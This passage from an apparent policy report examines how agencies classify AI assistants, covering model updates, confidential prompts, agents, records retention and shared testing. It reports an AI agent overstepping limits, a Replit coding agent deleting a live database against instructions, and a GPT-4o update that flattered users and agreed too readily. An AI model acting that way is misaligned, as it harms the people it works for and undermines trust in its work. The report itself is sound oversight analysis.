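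The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, explains that the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by their risk and, under separate rules, the general-purpose models behind assistants by their capabilities. The capability check is aimed at what powerful models could do, so a model that is slightly bad at reading benefit forms would probably pass it.

### A product that changes after the decision

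During the Veterans Affairs audit, neither assistant could search the web, and the inspectors warned that their information was out of date. The health service has since reported that web search is on in Copilot Chat. This may well help clinicians who ask about current treatment, but answers can now draw on web pages that no one at the department chose, and any earlier judgement about the tool was based on a product that worked differently.

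Sometimes a supplier changes the model itself. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. An official who asked that version whether her suspicion of a claimant was justified might have got a more encouraging answer than she would have a week earlier.

OMB no longer requires agencies to review a determination again when the conditions of use change. The other three systems still have rules for tools that change, though Canada's would cover the addition of web search but perhaps not a change of tone. These rules work only if the office knows the product has changed, and an assistant's supplier may change it without asking. Officials at four agencies told GAO that the rapid development of generative AI made it harder to set policies for it. Veterans Affairs has rightly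 promised to update its list of clinical assistants as new capabilities reach staff.

### Confidential data in prompts

An official who pastes a claimant's medical file into the wrong chatbot can cause harm even if they ignore the answer. The American test does not cover this harm because it concerns only what a decision is based on. The European list classifies systems by their purpose, not by what people type into them. Canada's questionnaire includes questions about data, but a department would not complete it for an assistant that only rewrites emails, even if the emails contain health records. In the United Kingdom, the requirement most likely to apply is a data protection assessment.

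Veterans Affairs authorises only VA GPT and Copilot Chat for patient information. In undated training slides, VA librarians list those two as "approved" and two outside services, Perplexity and OpenEvidence, as "allowed", and tell staff that the department cannot vet every new product. A nurse who doesn't know the distinction might take "allowed" as permission to paste in a patient's history.

Ordinary privacy rules are the main protection here, and agencies take them seriously. Officials at ten of the 12 agencies GAO studied in 2025 named existing federal policy, such as privacy rules, as a possible obstacle to using generative AI. The rules also have gaps. HSToday's *GAO* reports that a later GAO audit found shortcomings in OMB's privacy guidance for AI and called on OMB to fix them. A control built into the software, such as one that blocks claim numbers from going to an unapproved service,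 would protect more people than a better definition of high-impact AI.

### Assistants that act

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as sending messages or changing records, rather than only writing answers. Classification works fairly well for planned agents. OMB's definition covers actions as well as decisions, and if software suspends a payment by itself, nobody can argue that an official made the choice. Canada requires a person to make the final decision at its top two levels, which would rule out some agents. In Europe, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines call for linked agentic systems to be assessed as a whole, so a supplier could not split a benefits agent into harmless pieces.

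Classification is poor at catching the risk that an agent will do something outside its job. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing. An accurate description of its purpose would not have mentioned deleting databases. Similarly, the benefits office could describe an agent as a scheduling aid, put it on the bulk list and give it access to the case system to see appointments. The label would cover the scheduling, but the danger depends on whether the agent can also edit or close cases.

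Staff can also create agents without a new purchase, for instance in Copilot Studio. An agency could require a new classification whenever someone gives an assistant permission to change records or contact the public. The system records the date a permission is granted, unlike a gradual change in habits.

### Which evidence survives for a later check

Evidence of how staff used an assistant may be gone by the time anyone asks whether the assistant's output was a principal basis for a decision. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives told agencies how federal records law applies to AI. An agency must keep a record until an approved schedule allows the agency to destroy it, but may discard other material freely.

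Reliance on the material in a decision is only one of the factors. Agencies should also consider whether they used it in official business, shared it, put it in their own systems, controlled it, or need it for legal or business reasons. For the benefits office, the National Archives guidance would probably work out like this:

| What the official does with the summary | Probable status | What an auditor could find a year later |
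|---|---|---|
| Reads it, then decides from the application | Not a record | The application and the decision |
| Saves it in the case file and uses it | Record | The summary, perhaps without the prompt |
| Turns it into the decision letter | Intermediary record, which the office may destroy once the letter exists | The letter |
| Relies on it but leaves it in the chat window | Unclear, because reliance points towards a record, but text that only the supplier holds may not count as one that the agency received | Possibly nothing |

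The office keeps the summary only if it thinks the summary affected the decision, but an auditor needs the summary to check whether it did. An office that wrongly believes its staff decide from the application will therefore discard, in good faith, the best evidence against that belief.

Usage logs have the same problem. The Archives holds that a log of employees' activity in an AI system does not become a record just because the agency keeps it, but does become one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. An agency may therefore delete its logs whenever it likes until somebody opens an investigation, and by then the logs from the relevant months may be gone.

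There are decent reasons for this policy. Officials have long thrown away rough notes, and the Archives applies the same principle to AI. Keeping every prompt permanently would be expensive, would mean storing a great deal of sensitive information and might discourage staff from asking simple questions. The guidance also lets agencies keep more when they need it for legal or business purposes. The benefits office could save the prompt, the summary and the final decision for one claim in 50. With 10,000 claims a year, that is 200 cases, enough for an auditor to see whether officials regularly repeat the assistant's mistakes.

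### Are labels on each use enough?

Supporters of classifying each use can point out that the Veterans Affairs audit does not show that the method failed. The department knew that clinicians were drafting notes with general-purpose assistants. It had already labeled a similar tool high-impact and chose not to apply that label here. A separate entry for clinical notes, a clear rule on permitted uses and some monitoring would have addressed most of the inspectors' concerns. A test of the whole product would have revealed little about whether doctors read their notes before signing them.

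That argument holds for drift and mostly for agents, but it is much weaker for shared errors, updates and leaked data. Those risks come from the product and its settings, which the individual office does not control and often cannot see.

Sample size is another reason to share the check. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an update has made an assistant leave out important facts more often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% of summaries to 5%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs to run roughly 590 applications through each version. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes about 4,700 per version. Few benefits offices could do that every time a supplier changes its model, and it would be wasteful for 30 of them to do it separately. The organisation that runs the platform could do it once and publish the result.

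A platform check has drawbacks too. Someone has to choose the test cases, and cases drawn from food assistance claims may miss a fault that affects only disability claims. Managers might also treat a pass as approval for any use, which would make the drift worse. The check would have to work alongside the labels on particular uses, and an office would still need to find out how its staff use the answers.

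### What agencies have tried

Staff rules are the most common measure. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Rapidly Expand Generative AI Use Despite Persistent Challenges, GAO Finds* summarises GAO's finding that 11 of the 12 agencies it studied had policies on generative AI and that all 12 trained staff in data protection. Veterans Affairs, one of the 12, warned staff in July 2023 that generative AI could seriously harm veterans' privacy and safety, but two years later it still could not tell how many clinicians were using it.

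The General Services Administration already tests models on its shared platform, so that is the natural place for a common check. The agency would need to repeat the tests after each update, use realistic government documents, and tell other agencies when the results get worse. There does not seem to be any published evaluation of whether its tests catch the kinds of error described here.

Agencies have done less with usage logs. At Veterans Affairs, inspectors had to judge interest from activity on discussion sites, which is a poor substitute for counting clinical prompts. The department could begin with a monthly count, by clinic, of prompts that contain a patient identifier. The count would not measure the quality of the notes, but it would show which clinics to check. Staff could fairly object if managers used the logs to judge their work, so the department should restrict who can see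 individual prompts.

OMB dropped the yearly certification in its 2024 rules before anyone could learn whether it changed how any AI uses were classified. Some agencies plan similar reviews. In its compliance plan, the National Archives (2025) promises periodic audits and assessments of its AI systems. For an assistant, a yearly review is probably less useful than a list of events that trigger a new one, such as the addition of web search, a new model, permission to change records, or a jump in the number of prompts that contain claim numbers. An IT office can detect all four without asking officials how much they rely on the assistant.
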